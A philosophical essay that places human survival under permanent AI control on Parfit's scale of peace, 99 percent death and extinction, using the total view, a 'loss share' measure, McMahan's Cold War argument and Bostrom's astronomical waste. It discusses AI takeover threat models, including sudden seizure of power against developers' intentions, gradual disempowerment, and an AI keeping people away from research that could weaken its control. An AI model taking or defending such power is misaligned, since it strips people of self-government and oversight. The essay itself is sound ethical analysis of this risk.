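# Human survival under AI control on Parfit's scale of peace, 99 percent death and extinction

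## Parfit's three outcomes and a fourth, survival under AI control

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk take seriously the possibility that AI systems will permanently take power from people. A human population might still go on living on Earth, perhaps quite comfortably. How bad would that be?

Permanent rule by an AI need not kill anyone, but on one influential way of adding up value it can rank right beside extinction, as a greater loss than a war that kills billions of people. A catastrophe can prevent future lives as well as harm the people alive at the time. Permanent AI rule could prevent most future lives even if it spared everyone now living, whereas most of those lives might still be possible after a war that killed almost everybody.

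### Two steps down

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, credits him with starting population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

The order of the three outcomes is not in dispute. Peace is best, a war that kills 99 percent of people is worse, and a war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the one between peace and the 99 percent war, though he cited no survey. He believed the difference between the 99 percent war and the war that kills everyone is "very much greater".

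Someone might pick the first step because it involves far more deaths. In a world of ten billion people, the 99 percent war kills 9.9 billion, and extinction adds the remaining 100 million. If deaths are what matters, the first step is 99 times as big as the second.

Parfit's comparison counts future generations as well as deaths. The Earth should stay habitable for something like another billion years, and the descendants of 100 million survivors could live through that time. Killing those survivors too would add far fewer deaths than the step from peace to 99 percent death, but it would prevent nearly all of human history, if most of that history is still to come.

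Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war eventually rebuild. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists several disasters short of extinction that would be about as bad, including a nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. If the 99 percent war ended that way, it would be much closer to Parfit's third outcome, extinction, than to his first, peace.

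### Adding up lives

Parfit said that two very different groups would agree with him. One of them, the classical utilitarians, reaches his conclusion by adding up happiness. The general form of their reasoning is now called the total view. As Chappell puts it, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, and the best outcome is the one with the largest sum.

Parfit called this the Impersonal Total Principle and gave two versions of it, both of which apply only if other things are equal. One adds up happiness and subtracts misery. The other, for people who think a good life takes more than happiness, adds up whatever makes a life worth living. "Welfare" can cover both, since it means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Welfare can be negative, in which case the life is worse than no life at all.

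Suppose that in one outcome ten billion people have lives worth 60 units of welfare each, and in a second outcome five billion have lives worth 100 each. The totals are 600 billion and 500 billion, so the first is better on the total view, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the second. Parfit illustrated this with two bottles, each a little more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle.

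Greaves states the view as a sum over everyone who ever lives, so a person born in the distant future counts exactly as much as a person alive today. With ten billion people at a time and lives of 100 years, every thousand years adds 100 billion lives. Within several thousand years, the people alive at the start are a very small part of the total.

Parfit also discussed the Average Principle, on which the best outcome is the one where lives go best on average. On this principle, the mere fact that fewer people would exist if an AI ruled is no objection to AI rule. Most of the case for ranking survival under an AI next to extinction depends on the number of good lives, which matters on the total view but not on the Average Principle.

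Parfit reported the utilitarians' reasoning but did not adopt their principle, the total view. He resisted it because it leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Judging survival under an AI by the total view therefore uses Parfit's scale but not a principle he accepted.

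### The fourth outcome

AI takeover is the usual name for the event that would bring about this outcome. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the term for AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses it more specifically for cases where the AIs act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, no other group of people controls them, and they end up with effectively all power, which they did not get through honest deals with humans. According to the essay, people who survive this still lose their power, and the future is probably much less good than it could have been.

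AI could take control gradually as well as through a sudden seizure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people could hand over important decisions and come to depend on the systems that make them, gradually losing their agency without any single decisive incident. The paper distinguishes this from extinction, which needs a separate argument because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an enormous disaster.

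Either route could end in what can be called custodial survival, where an AI that people do not control holds power permanently and keeps a human population alive on Earth. Such worlds could differ greatly in how many people there are, how well they live, how long the arrangement lasts, and whether people can ever take back control.

Custodial survival could involve very different numbers of people. An AI could leave the Earth more or less as it is, with ten billion people on it. It could also wreck the oceans and the living world through its own industrial growth and keep some people alive in a shelter. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats this second outcome as a real possibility if the AI cares only very slightly about human survival. The population in that case might be thousands of times smaller.

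How well these people would live is much less clear. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that considers this kind of future likely, is fairly optimistic. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them, but a technologically mature AI would have no use for humans and so no practical reason to make their lives worse. If it cared about humans even a little, it could give them very good lives using a trivial share of its resources.

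This seems right, but it removes only one reason for treating people badly. An AI that picked up some strange preference about humans during its training could treat them badly even if it gained nothing useful by doing so. Greaves gives a bleaker example in which a human totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most of the people who live afterwards have very low welfare. We can't infer from permanent control alone which of these outcomes would follow.

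Duration matters in the same way as numbers, since a civilisation of a given size that lasts twice as long contains twice as many lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is gloomier on this point. Even if an AI runs things well within the share of matter and energy it allots to humanity, a small share limits how long a civilisation of a given size can last. Humanity also could not outlast the Earth if people were not allowed to leave it.

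On the total view, the value of an outcome is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. The number of lives is the number of people alive at a time, multiplied by the number of years the population lasts and divided by the length of a life. A tenth of the population living equally well for a tenth of the time therefore yields one percent of the value. If average welfare is negative, a larger population that lasts longer makes the outcome worse.

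The ability to regain control differs from the first three variables because it determines whether they stay as they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test based on whether people still have working decision rights, a way to replace the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If they do, this is not yet custodial survival, strictly speaking, however much the AI runs.

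People under an AI's control may find it very hard to know whether their loss is permanent, and they might mistake it for a temporary one for a very long time. Greaves describes a similar case called Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has in fact made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everybody else might rationally go on hoping for as long as humanity exists. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and anyone who learned the truth later would only be finding out about a catastrophe that had already happened.

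### The loss share

A single measure of how far down an outcome lies helps to place custodial survival on Parfit's scale. Greaves provides most of what is needed for one. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount of value that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Specifying a painless extinction keeps the suffering of the dying out of the measure. The measure also excludes anything that would happen with or without us, such as the pleasures of aliens who never come into contact with humans.

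The loss share of an outcome is then the fraction of this value that the outcome destroys, with peace as the starting point:

loss share = (value of peace − value of the outcome) ÷ (value of peace − value of extinction)

An outcome's loss share is the fraction of the value lost in extinction that is also lost in that outcome, so peace scores 0 and extinction scores 1. If peace is worth 100, custodial survival 3 and extinction 0, the loss share of custodial survival is (100 − 3) ÷ (100 − 0), or 0.97.

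Survival under AI control could be worse than extinction or better than peace, so its loss share could be above 1 or below 0. If life under the AI were so miserable that the outcome was worth −20, the loss share would be 1.2. If the AI managed things better than people would have managed them for themselves, and the outcome was worth 110, the loss share would be −0.1.

Parfit's disagreement with ordinary opinion is easy to put in these terms. Someone who thinks that the first step down is the bigger one gives the 99 percent war a loss share above 0.5. Parfit would put it far below that. (The war that kills everyone comes out very slightly above 1, since it adds a great deal of pain to the extinction.)

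Setting extinction at 0 is a convention and doesn't imply that a world without people has no value. The loss share is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on where zero is or on the size of the unit. Adding 500 to every value in the example gives (600 − 503) ÷ (600 − 500), which is still 0.97, and if every value is multiplied by seven, the sevens cancel. Temperature differences work the same way. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as big in Fahrenheit, even though 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on that scale is also a convention.

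Subtracting the value of one outcome from another is useful in practice because the total view counts everyone who has ever lived, and nobody knows how much welfare there has been so far. That amount is the same in every outcome, so it cancels out. Greaves notes more generally, in a footnote, that once the value of the future is a difference between two outcomes, one can talk about fractions of it without any privileged zero.

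The formula requires peace to be better than extinction. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative and the ratio loses its intended meaning. Most people will accept that peace is better, but some who give great weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, will not.

Greaves uses nearly the same ratio to define an existential catastrophe. An event qualifies if it reduces the expected value of the future (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) by more than some large fraction of what painless extinction would take away. She suggests 90 percent for the fraction and says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She measures the loss from the future as it stands, with all its dangers, whereas the loss share measures it from peace. If the future as it stands has an expected value of 60, custodial survival at 3 destroys 95 percent of that value and counts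 as an existential catastrophe on either threshold.

Expected value can also account for doubt about whether the AI's control is permanent. Suppose people have a one in ten chance of regaining control early enough to get the full 100, and a nine in ten chance of staying at 3. The expected value is 10 + 2.7, or 12.7, and the loss share falls from 0.97 to about 0.87. The chance of regaining control contributes 10 of the 12.7, so when life under the AI is worth this little compared with peace, even a modest chance of recovery can matter more than what that life is like.

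Custodial survival can be much better than extinction even when the loss share, which measures only the fraction of the future lost, is near 1. People alive at the time may live out their lives instead of being killed. And if 100 stands for an enormous future, 3 percent of it may still contain far more welfare than the world has contained up to now. These calculations count only human lives, and including the AI's own possible welfare could change the results.

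The 3 and the 100 are invented, and the loss share depends as much on the 100 as on the 3. If life under the AI is still worth 3 but people left to themselves would only ever have achieved 4, the loss share drops from 0.97 to 0.25.

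## 1984 to 1986: a future of a billion years on Earth

Parfit defended his view of the two steps in only a few sentences. He set the billion or more habitable years still to come against the few thousand since civilisation began. If people don't destroy themselves, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history. He compared the whole of that history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has gone by. (If civilisation is 5,000 years old, it is about four tenths of a second.)

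### Counting the lives

If ten billion people are alive at a time and each lives 100 years, each century contains ten billion lives. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the future under peace contains about 10¹⁷ lives. This Earth-only baseline assumes that people at peace would have survived for about a billion years and never settled anywhere else.

Now suppose that a war kills 99 percent of people, and that the survivors' descendants need 1,000 years to get back to ten billion people living as well as before. At worst, those ten centuries contain nothing of value, so the war loses ten billion lives per century, or 10¹¹ of the 10¹⁷ future lives. Its loss share is therefore about 0.000001. The further step to extinction takes away everything else, which makes it about a million times as big a loss as the war, although the war was 99 times as big when only deaths were counted.

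Horrible years of recovery would add little to the loss. Even if ten billion people lived through all ten centuries, with lives as bad as ordinary lives are good, the loss would only double, to two in a million.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had published a similar calculation the year before, in a *Foreign Affairs* article on how nuclear war would affect the climate. He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. On these assumptions, some 500 trillion people were yet to come, and extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. Both calculations arrive at a million by coincidence. Sagan's future is a hundred times shorter, and he compared it with the deaths in a smaller war, without counting losses from a slow recovery. If ten million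 years is right, the 99 percent war has a loss share of one in ten thousand, and the second step is still vastly greater than the first.

The estimate of a billion years has held up fairly well. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, recount that in 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that plant life would last only another 100 million years. The Sun brightens as it ages, and in a warmer climate rock weathers faster and draws carbon dioxide out of the air until plants have too little to survive. In 1992 Caldeira and Kasting put the end at 0.9 to 1.5 billion years from now. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) raised this to as much as 1.86 billion, with plants dying from heat rather than from lack of carbon dioxide. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly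 Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested that result against less favourable assumptions about seafloor weathering and found that more than a billion years remains likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model gives plants up to about 1.8 billion years.

One of the limits for plants in these models is a temperature of 50 degrees Celsius, but most of the planet would presumably be unbearable for people well before it got that hot. However, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) describes enormous engineering projects that could keep the Earth habitable long after the Sun would otherwise have made it too hot.

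A billion years seems a reasonable round number, and Parfit's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The war would eliminate one part in 100,000 of a future lasting 100 million years, and a little over half a part in a million of one lasting 1.8 billion.

### Whether the survivors rebuild

The figure of one in a million assumes that the population recovers. If it stays at 100 million for the rest of the billion years, only 10¹⁵ people ever live, and the loss share is 0.99 even if their lives are as good as before. If the survivors of the same war die out after a few generations, the loss share is almost exactly 1.

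The speed of recovery hardly matters. Even a recovery that took a million years, longer than our species has existed, would lose only one part in a thousand of the future. But if there is one chance in a hundred that the survivors never rebuild and die out instead, that alone gives the war an expected loss share of 0.01, ten thousand times the loss from the 1,000-year delay. The two losses would be equal only if the risk of failure were as low as one in a million, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that confident about the aftermath of a nuclear war.

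An interview introduction by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes two ways recovery could fail. People could bungle it and all die within decades, or they could stabilise things and persist for hundreds or thousands of years without ever fully recovering. On the total view, the long stagnation is slightly better than the quick death, but either would lose nearly all the future's potential value if it were permanent.

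History is only mildly reassuring about recovery. According to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population. But Rome was one city, and other societies carried on while it shrank, whereas a collapse of the whole world at once has no precedent.

Computer models can't fill this gap yet. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. In the futures where collapse can happen, the typical delay before recovery ranges from 20 to 100 years, but they chose those delays to fit each story, without any empirical basis. The model can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is, because it assumes that a collapsed civilisation always starts to recover after the delay.

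A different danger is that collapses might recur. In the worst of the ten futures, civilisation is active for only about 38 percent of the time. If that pattern continued for a billion years, and hardly anyone lived during the dormant periods, the loss share would be about 0.62, whereas a single delay would add almost nothing to the loss on this baseline.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. A billion years leaves room for 100,000 attempts of 10,000 years each. This helps only if people survive between attempts and if whatever stopped the first recovery, such as a lack of easily reached fuel, doesn't stop every later one.

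At worst, the one percent who survive Parfit's middle outcome would die too. In 1983 a group of biologists met to consider the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities might cause. Sagan reported that they could not rule out human extinction. If they were right, most of the expected badness of a large nuclear war came from the chance that it would cause extinction, Parfit's third outcome.

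### Custodial survival on the same baseline

Under custodial survival, people never recover control, so the value of this outcome depends on what the permanent arrangement is like. If peace is worth 10¹⁷ lives, each at a welfare of 1, some possible arrangements have the following values.

| Life under the AI | Future lives | Welfare per life | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people, living as well as under peace | 10¹⁷ | 1 | 0 |
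| Ten billion people, living half as well | 10¹⁷ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten million people, living as well as under peace | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 0.999 |
| One last generation of ten billion people | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 0.9999999 |
| Ten billion people with lives slightly worse than nothing | 10¹⁷ | −0.1 | 1.1 |

All but the last generation continue for the full billion years. The table also assumes that humanity would have lasted that long at peace, which is open to doubt.

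Custodial survival is exactly as good as peace if ten billion people live well throughout. A population of only ten million would put it close to extinction on the scale, even if everyone lives well. Their lives would have to be a thousand times better than lives under peace to make up for the smaller population.

An AI could take over without killing anyone, let the population fall to 100 million through low birth rates, and keep it there. The 99 percent war also leaves 100 million people, after killing 9.9 billion, but the population can then grow back to ten billion. Because the population under the AI never recovers, the bloodless takeover has a loss share of 0.99 on the total view, nearly a million times that of the war.

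In the last-generation case, the AI again kills nobody. It looks after ten billion people for the rest of their lives, but they have no children. Parfit credited the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick with the claim that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. But Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, described a universal refusal to have children, and he meant that this would be the greatest crime from a utilitarian point of view, assuming that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. So his example was already a comfortable last generation, though its members chose not to have children.

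Sidgwick also saw nothing desirable in the "mere existence of human organisms, even if prolonged to eternity". He valued survival only because he supposed that human life is, on the whole, happy. If it isn't, survival makes things worse, and the more people survive, the worse it is. Ten million people whose lives are as bad as ordinary lives are good would give a loss share of 1.001. Ten billion people whose lives are only slightly worse than nothing would give 1.1, a hundred times as far past extinction.

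A loss share close to 0 can also be misleading. If ten billion people live under the AI for the whole period and their lives are one percent worse than they would have been, the loss share is 0.01. The loss is ten thousand times that from the 99 percent war with recovery, even though this future looks like peace and the people might never notice the difference. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the total view, since it is hard to believe that a slight permanent dullness could be worse than killing 9.9 billion people. A defender can reply that a billion years of slight dullness, spread over 10¹⁷ lives, is much larger than we can imagine, though I don't think anyone should find that reply entirely comforting.

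On this baseline, where custodial survival falls depends on population, welfare and duration, and the loss of control matters only through its effects on them. Its effect on welfare depends on which of the three kinds of theory Parfit distinguished is right. If a good life is a happy one, people who are happy under the AI lose nothing. If it is one in which people's desires are fulfilled, they lose something whenever they want to run their own affairs and can't. On the third kind, the Objective List Theory, some things are good or bad for us whatever we want, and Parfit's examples of the bad ones included being deceived and losing liberty or dignity.

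If liberty is on the objective list of things that make a life go well, the top row of the table may be impossible, because people under permanent AI control can't live quite as well as free people. How much worse their lives are depends on how much liberty counts relative to the other goods on the list. If losing it takes away a tenth of the value of a life, an otherwise perfect custodianship has a loss share of 0.1. The same arrangement would be nearly as bad as extinction only if losing liberty took away nearly everything that makes a life worth living.

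### Sciences, arts and a just community

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him, and the utilitarians were one. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods". Parfit named the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just community of everyone in the world. For this group, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit thought the greatest progress might be in ethics without religion, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

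This view doesn't depend on a billion years or ten billion people. Parfit wrote of achievements in future centuries, and if what counts is how high they reach, a few thousand good years might contain most of the value. Ten million people who kept doing first-rate work could therefore preserve much of what matters, though on the total view they are at 0.999. If ten billion contented people had nothing left to achieve but were as well off as they would be in peace, the outcome would be as good as peace on the total view, but a disaster in the eyes of Parfit's second group.

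Of all this, the arts seem the most likely to continue under an AI. People could still write great novels if an AI controlled the power stations, though censorship might stop them.

Science is harder to judge. An AI able to control the planet permanently would probably know most of what human scientists could hope to discover. People could still work things out for themselves, as a student can prove a theorem without looking up the answer, but it isn't clear that this is the kind of achievement this group had in mind. The AI would also have a motive to keep people away from research that could weaken its control, such as work on computing or weapons.

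Custody does the most damage to the prospect of a just world community. People who can't change the terms they live under, or remove whoever sets them, are not obviously members of a wholly just community, even if an AI shares things out more fairly than any government ever has, as it perhaps could. Parfit also wrote of higher achievements in the "struggle" for such a community, and people whom an AI has simply placed in fair conditions haven't achieved anything by it. Moral progress faces the same obstacle, because people who come to believe that one of their institutions is unjust can abolish it if they are at peace, but can only ask for its abolition if an AI is in control.

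On this view, self-government therefore matters both because it is plausibly part of what makes a community just and because people need it to act on what they learn about ethics. Losing it reduces total welfare only if individual lives go worse.

Sidgwick listed freedom among the ideal goods that people sometimes prefer to pleasure. He observed that a man may choose "freedom and penury" over "luxurious servitude", even though servitude would be more pleasant, because he hates having his will subject to someone else's. Feeling free isn't enough for this man, since he would think he had chosen wrongly if he learned that his freedom was an illusion. This matters for Greaves's Secret lock-in, where only the rulers know that their regime is permanent. People who falsely believe they can still win back control may be just as happy as people who really can, but they lack the actual freedom that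 Sidgwick's man wanted.

Sidgwick himself rejected the view. He thought that when we reflect calmly, we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, beauty or freedom only by the happiness they bring. He added that people ordinarily praise these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, and that it would be paradoxical to go on valuing freedom if we were certain it did nothing for happiness. He admitted that this second argument wasn't conclusive, and it is particularly weak here. Freedom and happiness mostly go together in ordinary life, so we can learn little from ordinary opinion about which of them people value for its own sake. Under a kind and permanent AI custodian, people would have happiness without freedom, and someone who still objected might be expressing the preference that Sidgwick thought would disappear on reflection.

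### Red or dead

Parfit's scale does not include conquest, which many people in the West feared most at the time. The Cold War argument over whether it was better to be "red" or dead is the closest equivalent from that period to comparing custodial survival with extinction. In *Nuclear deterrence and future generations*, the philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986) thought that people usually argued about it too narrowly, with some asking only whether they personally would want to live under Soviet rule and others only what would be best for their own country. Both groups left out people elsewhere and everyone not yet born.

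His own argument, which he wrote in the spring of 1983, runs like this:

- 1a. For future generations, nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination.
- 1b. It would also be worse for people in the United States and in allied countries that the war reached.
- 1c. It would be worse for the rest of the world too, including the Soviets.
- 2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
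- 3. Nuclear deterrence will very probably prevent Soviet domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
- 4. If the United States gave up nuclear weapons and relied on other defences, war would become less likely. Domination would become more likely, but not by significantly more.
- 5. The other bad effects of disarming would not outweigh this gain.
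- 6. It is better to make a very bad outcome less likely, even at the price of making a significantly less bad one more likely, if the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and nothing else outweighs the benefit.

McMahan concluded that unilateral nuclear disarmament would be better than deterrence as the United States then practised it, though he left open whether a very small arsenal might be better still. The premises about policy are easy to dispute, and he admitted that he lacked the space to defend them fully, but only the first three comparisons matter for custodial survival.

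He argued that most people already alive would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people who had lived under it evidently did. Those who would rather die could still choose death under Soviet rule, he replied, whereas a nuclear war would give no such choice to people who would rather live. The war would therefore override more people's choices, which is a problem for anyone who prefers death to domination for the sake of liberty. He also quoted the historian Michael Howard's view that the differences between the West and the Soviet Union would seem almost insignificant to the survivors of a nuclear war. Any regime that emerged afterward would be authoritarian anyway.

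McMahan spent most of the second half of the paper on premise 1a. An opponent might say that people who never exist lose nothing, while people who do exist can suffer under Soviet rule, so concern for future generations counts only against surrender. McMahan answered with an argument of Parfit's. Soviet rule would change who met whom and when they conceived their children, until everyone alive owed their existence to it. As long as their lives were worth living, they couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. The reason to spare future generations from Soviet rule therefore also has to be impersonal. McMahan thought that, impersonally, it surely matters more that there are future people with worthwhile lives than that they are free of Soviet rule, especially since that rule "could not be expected to last forever."

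McMahan also argued directly that we have a reason to create happy people. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, other things being equal, to have a child whose life would be worse than nothing, and he thought the best explanation is that it would be bad for the child. But if coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone. So if we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a moral reason to create people with good lives, and extinction would withhold that benefit from an enormous number of them.

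One way out is to say that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists is nobody. McMahan replied with an example from Parfit. A policy brings small benefits now and lowers the quality of life in the distant future, but it also changes who will be born. The people who live later have lives worth living and would not have existed otherwise, so the policy is bad for no one. It still seems plainly wrong. This is a good reply, but it doesn't quite establish that we have a reason to create happy people. Someone could agree that if there will be future people, it is better for them to have better lives, without thinking it matters whether there are any.

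McMahan saw a further difficulty with counting lives. Suppose people could double the number of future people by settling a second planet. Staying on Earth would then prevent about as many lives as extinction would if there were no second planet to settle. Yet hardly anyone thinks staying would be as bad as extinction. He thought extinction was worse because it also takes much of the meaning out of the lives of the people who see it coming and ends the development of human culture.

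Custodial survival looks relatively good under that explanation, because an AI that confined people to Earth but left their culture free to develop would prevent a great many lives without doing the other damage. McMahan treated the quality of lives and their number as separate values, with quality counting for more, rather than defending the total view. He held that below a certain quality, no increase in numbers could make up for a further decline. He would therefore probably have given ten billion people living half as well a lower value than the one in the table, and ten million people living well a higher one.

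### From Soviet rule to AI rule

Much of this applies to an AI. It would also change who is born, so most people under its rule could not say it had made them worse off. The argument about people who prefer death also applies, provided the AI lets them die. An AI that prevented suicide, perhaps because its goal was to keep as many people alive as possible, would remove the choice that McMahan's reply depends on.

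McMahan's evidence applies less well to an AI takeover. He could look at how people were living in Poland or the Soviet Union and ask whether their lives were worth living, but nobody has lived under an AI that took over the world. The rulers he had in mind were also human, with needs like other people's and children who would have to live in the same world, and they would have had no obvious reason to hold the Earth's population at ten million.

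The Soviets were also weak compared with the AI in this scenario. McMahan expected them to run into "predictably insurmountable problems" if they tried to control a country as large and hostile as the United States. An AI with permanent power has, by definition, already overcome those problems.

Whether domination is permanent makes the biggest difference. Suppose it halves everyone's welfare. On the total view, a century of domination is a loss equivalent to five billion lives, a twentieth of the loss from the 99 percent war even when recovery is certain. Domination becomes worse than the war only after 2,000 years. If it lasts the full billion years, its loss share is 0.5, 500,000 times the war's.

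If the war also has one chance in a hundred of ending humanity, domination would have to last about 20 million years to be as bad. But if domination never ends, the war is worse only if it is more likely than not to kill everyone. McMahan wrote that most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely, though in a note he added later he said that the research on nuclear winter had made it much more probable. On the total view, his remark that Soviet rule wouldn't last for ever is one of the most important things he said, though it looks like an afterthought in the paper. Without it, premise 1a could easily be false of a war that some people survive.

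Extinction is still worse than permanent domination as long as life under domination is worth living, which it may not be. According to *Global catastrophic risk*, the economist Bryan Caplan has written that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". On the total view, that could be true only if average welfare under totalitarianism were below zero, however long it lasted.

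We should be careful about assuming that any regime could last for a billion years. *Weak point in “most important century”*, whose writer believes that AI could make societies stable for that long, lists this among the weakest parts of the argument and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". If there were an even chance that people would regain control within the first few thousand years, and then have the future they would have had under peace, the expected loss share of any custodial arrangement would roughly halve.

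## 2003 to 2021: other stars enter the calculation

Parfit's comparison counted only the billion years that the Earth would remain habitable. If people could also live around other stars, the future at stake is far larger, and human survival under AI control moves from one end of his scale to the other.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the part of the universe we can reach. By his argument, each year of delay in settling it prevents a great many lives worth living, and he tried to estimate the number.

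### Ten billion people per star

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumed that an average star could support ten billion biological humans. Multiplying the two gives 10²³ people alive at a time, ten trillion times as many as the ten billion on Earth.

If each life lasts 100 years, that makes 10²³ lives per century, or about 3 × 10¹³ for every second of delay. Bostrom rounded the figure per second up to 10¹⁴, which is about three times too high, but the difference doesn't affect anything that follows.

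Bostrom's assumption of ten billion people per star amounts to one Earth per star, which is very modest in terms of energy. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, notes that the Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and estimates from this that the Solar System could support 20 quintillion people (2 × 10¹⁹). The assumption is bolder in other ways, because many stars are much dimmer than the Sun and nobody has yet lived away from the Earth without regular supplies from it.

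Bostrom used the supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, although it holds only a small part of what we could settle. He added in a note that the larger the region, the less sure we can be of arriving before another civilisation has taken much of it.

His second figure is for minds running on computers. He cited an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and assumed that a human brain needs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ human minds at normal speed, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. This figure depends on much more than the biological one. Somebody has to be able to build such computers, the estimate of the brain's computing needs has to be roughly right, and the simulated people have to be conscious, since otherwise they have no welfare to add up.

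The biological figure is enough for a cosmic baseline. If 10²³ people are alive at a time for a billion years, 10³⁰ people live in all, compared with 10¹⁷ on the Earth-only baseline. Settlers would need time to spread. The supercluster is more than 100 million light years across, so ships travelling at half the speed of light would take over 200 million years to cross it. That delay removes a noticeable part of the billion years but hardly changes the comparison, because the cosmic total is ten trillion times larger.

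### The war and the custodian change places

Suppose an AI takes power without killing anyone, and for the next billion years ten billion people at a time live on Earth as well as they would have at peace. The loss share is 0 on the Earth-only baseline. The cosmic baseline has a population of 10²³, which is 10¹³ times as large, so the loss share there is 1 − 10⁻¹³. Fifty-three minutes in the settled supercluster would include as many years of life as a billion years on Earth under the AI.

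Better lives can't close this gap, since each would have to be ten trillion times as good, and misery hardly widens it. If the ten billion people had lives as bad as ordinary lives are good, the loss share would be 1 + 10⁻¹³. A paradise on Earth and a hell on Earth would be almost in the same place on the scale because both are measured against such a large future. The difference between them is still worth 2 × 10¹⁷ good lives, the same as on the Earth-only baseline, so anyone who had to choose between the two custodians would have just as much reason to care.

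If the descendants of the 99 percent war's survivors need 1,000 years to recover, and then settle the stars as humanity would have done without the war, settlement happens 1,000 years late. At 10²³ lives per century, the delay prevents 10²⁴ lives, ten million times as many as the Earth could hold in a billion years. That is still only a millionth of the 10³⁰ lives at stake, so the share of lives lost to the war is the same as before.

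In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The war slightly delays the curve's great rise. Custody prevents the rise and leaves the curve flat and close to the bottom, though life can look perfectly healthy to the people living under it.

| Outcome | People killed | Loss share, Earth-only baseline | Loss share, cosmic baseline |
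|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent war, full recovery after 1,000 years | 9.9 billion | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 99 percent war, recovery on Earth but no settlement of the stars | 9.9 billion | 0.000001 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |
| Custodial survival of ten billion people living well | 0 | 0 | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |
| Painless extinction | 10 billion | 1 | 1 |

The second row of the table shows that the war stays next to peace only on the demanding assumption that the survivors recover and then leave Earth. Previously, they only had to get back to ten billion people living well on Earth. If they do that but never leave, perhaps because they have used up a resource they needed or have lost interest, they end up where the custodian would have put them. On the total view, a war that kills 99 percent of people is then as bad as a takeover that kills nobody, apart from the deaths and the slow recovery, which are too small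 to affect the comparison.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should focus on making technology safe, even though his figures for the losses from delay seem to favor developing it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would probably last for years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one percent of a billion years is ten million. The same reasoning distinguishes the war with full recovery, which is a delay, from the takeover, in which custody is a permanent loss.

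In practice, nobody would know for certain which of the two they were facing. A chance of regaining control already mattered a lot when life under the AI was worth 3 out of 100. On the cosmic baseline, even one chance in ten trillion of regaining it early enough to settle the stars would be worth as much as the billion years of good lives under the AI. The expected loss share of a takeover that spares everyone is therefore almost exactly the probability that people never regain control. The expected loss share of the 99 percent war is about the probability that it permanently prevents settlement. The comparison between the takeover and the war therefore depends on these two probabilities, not on the number of dead.

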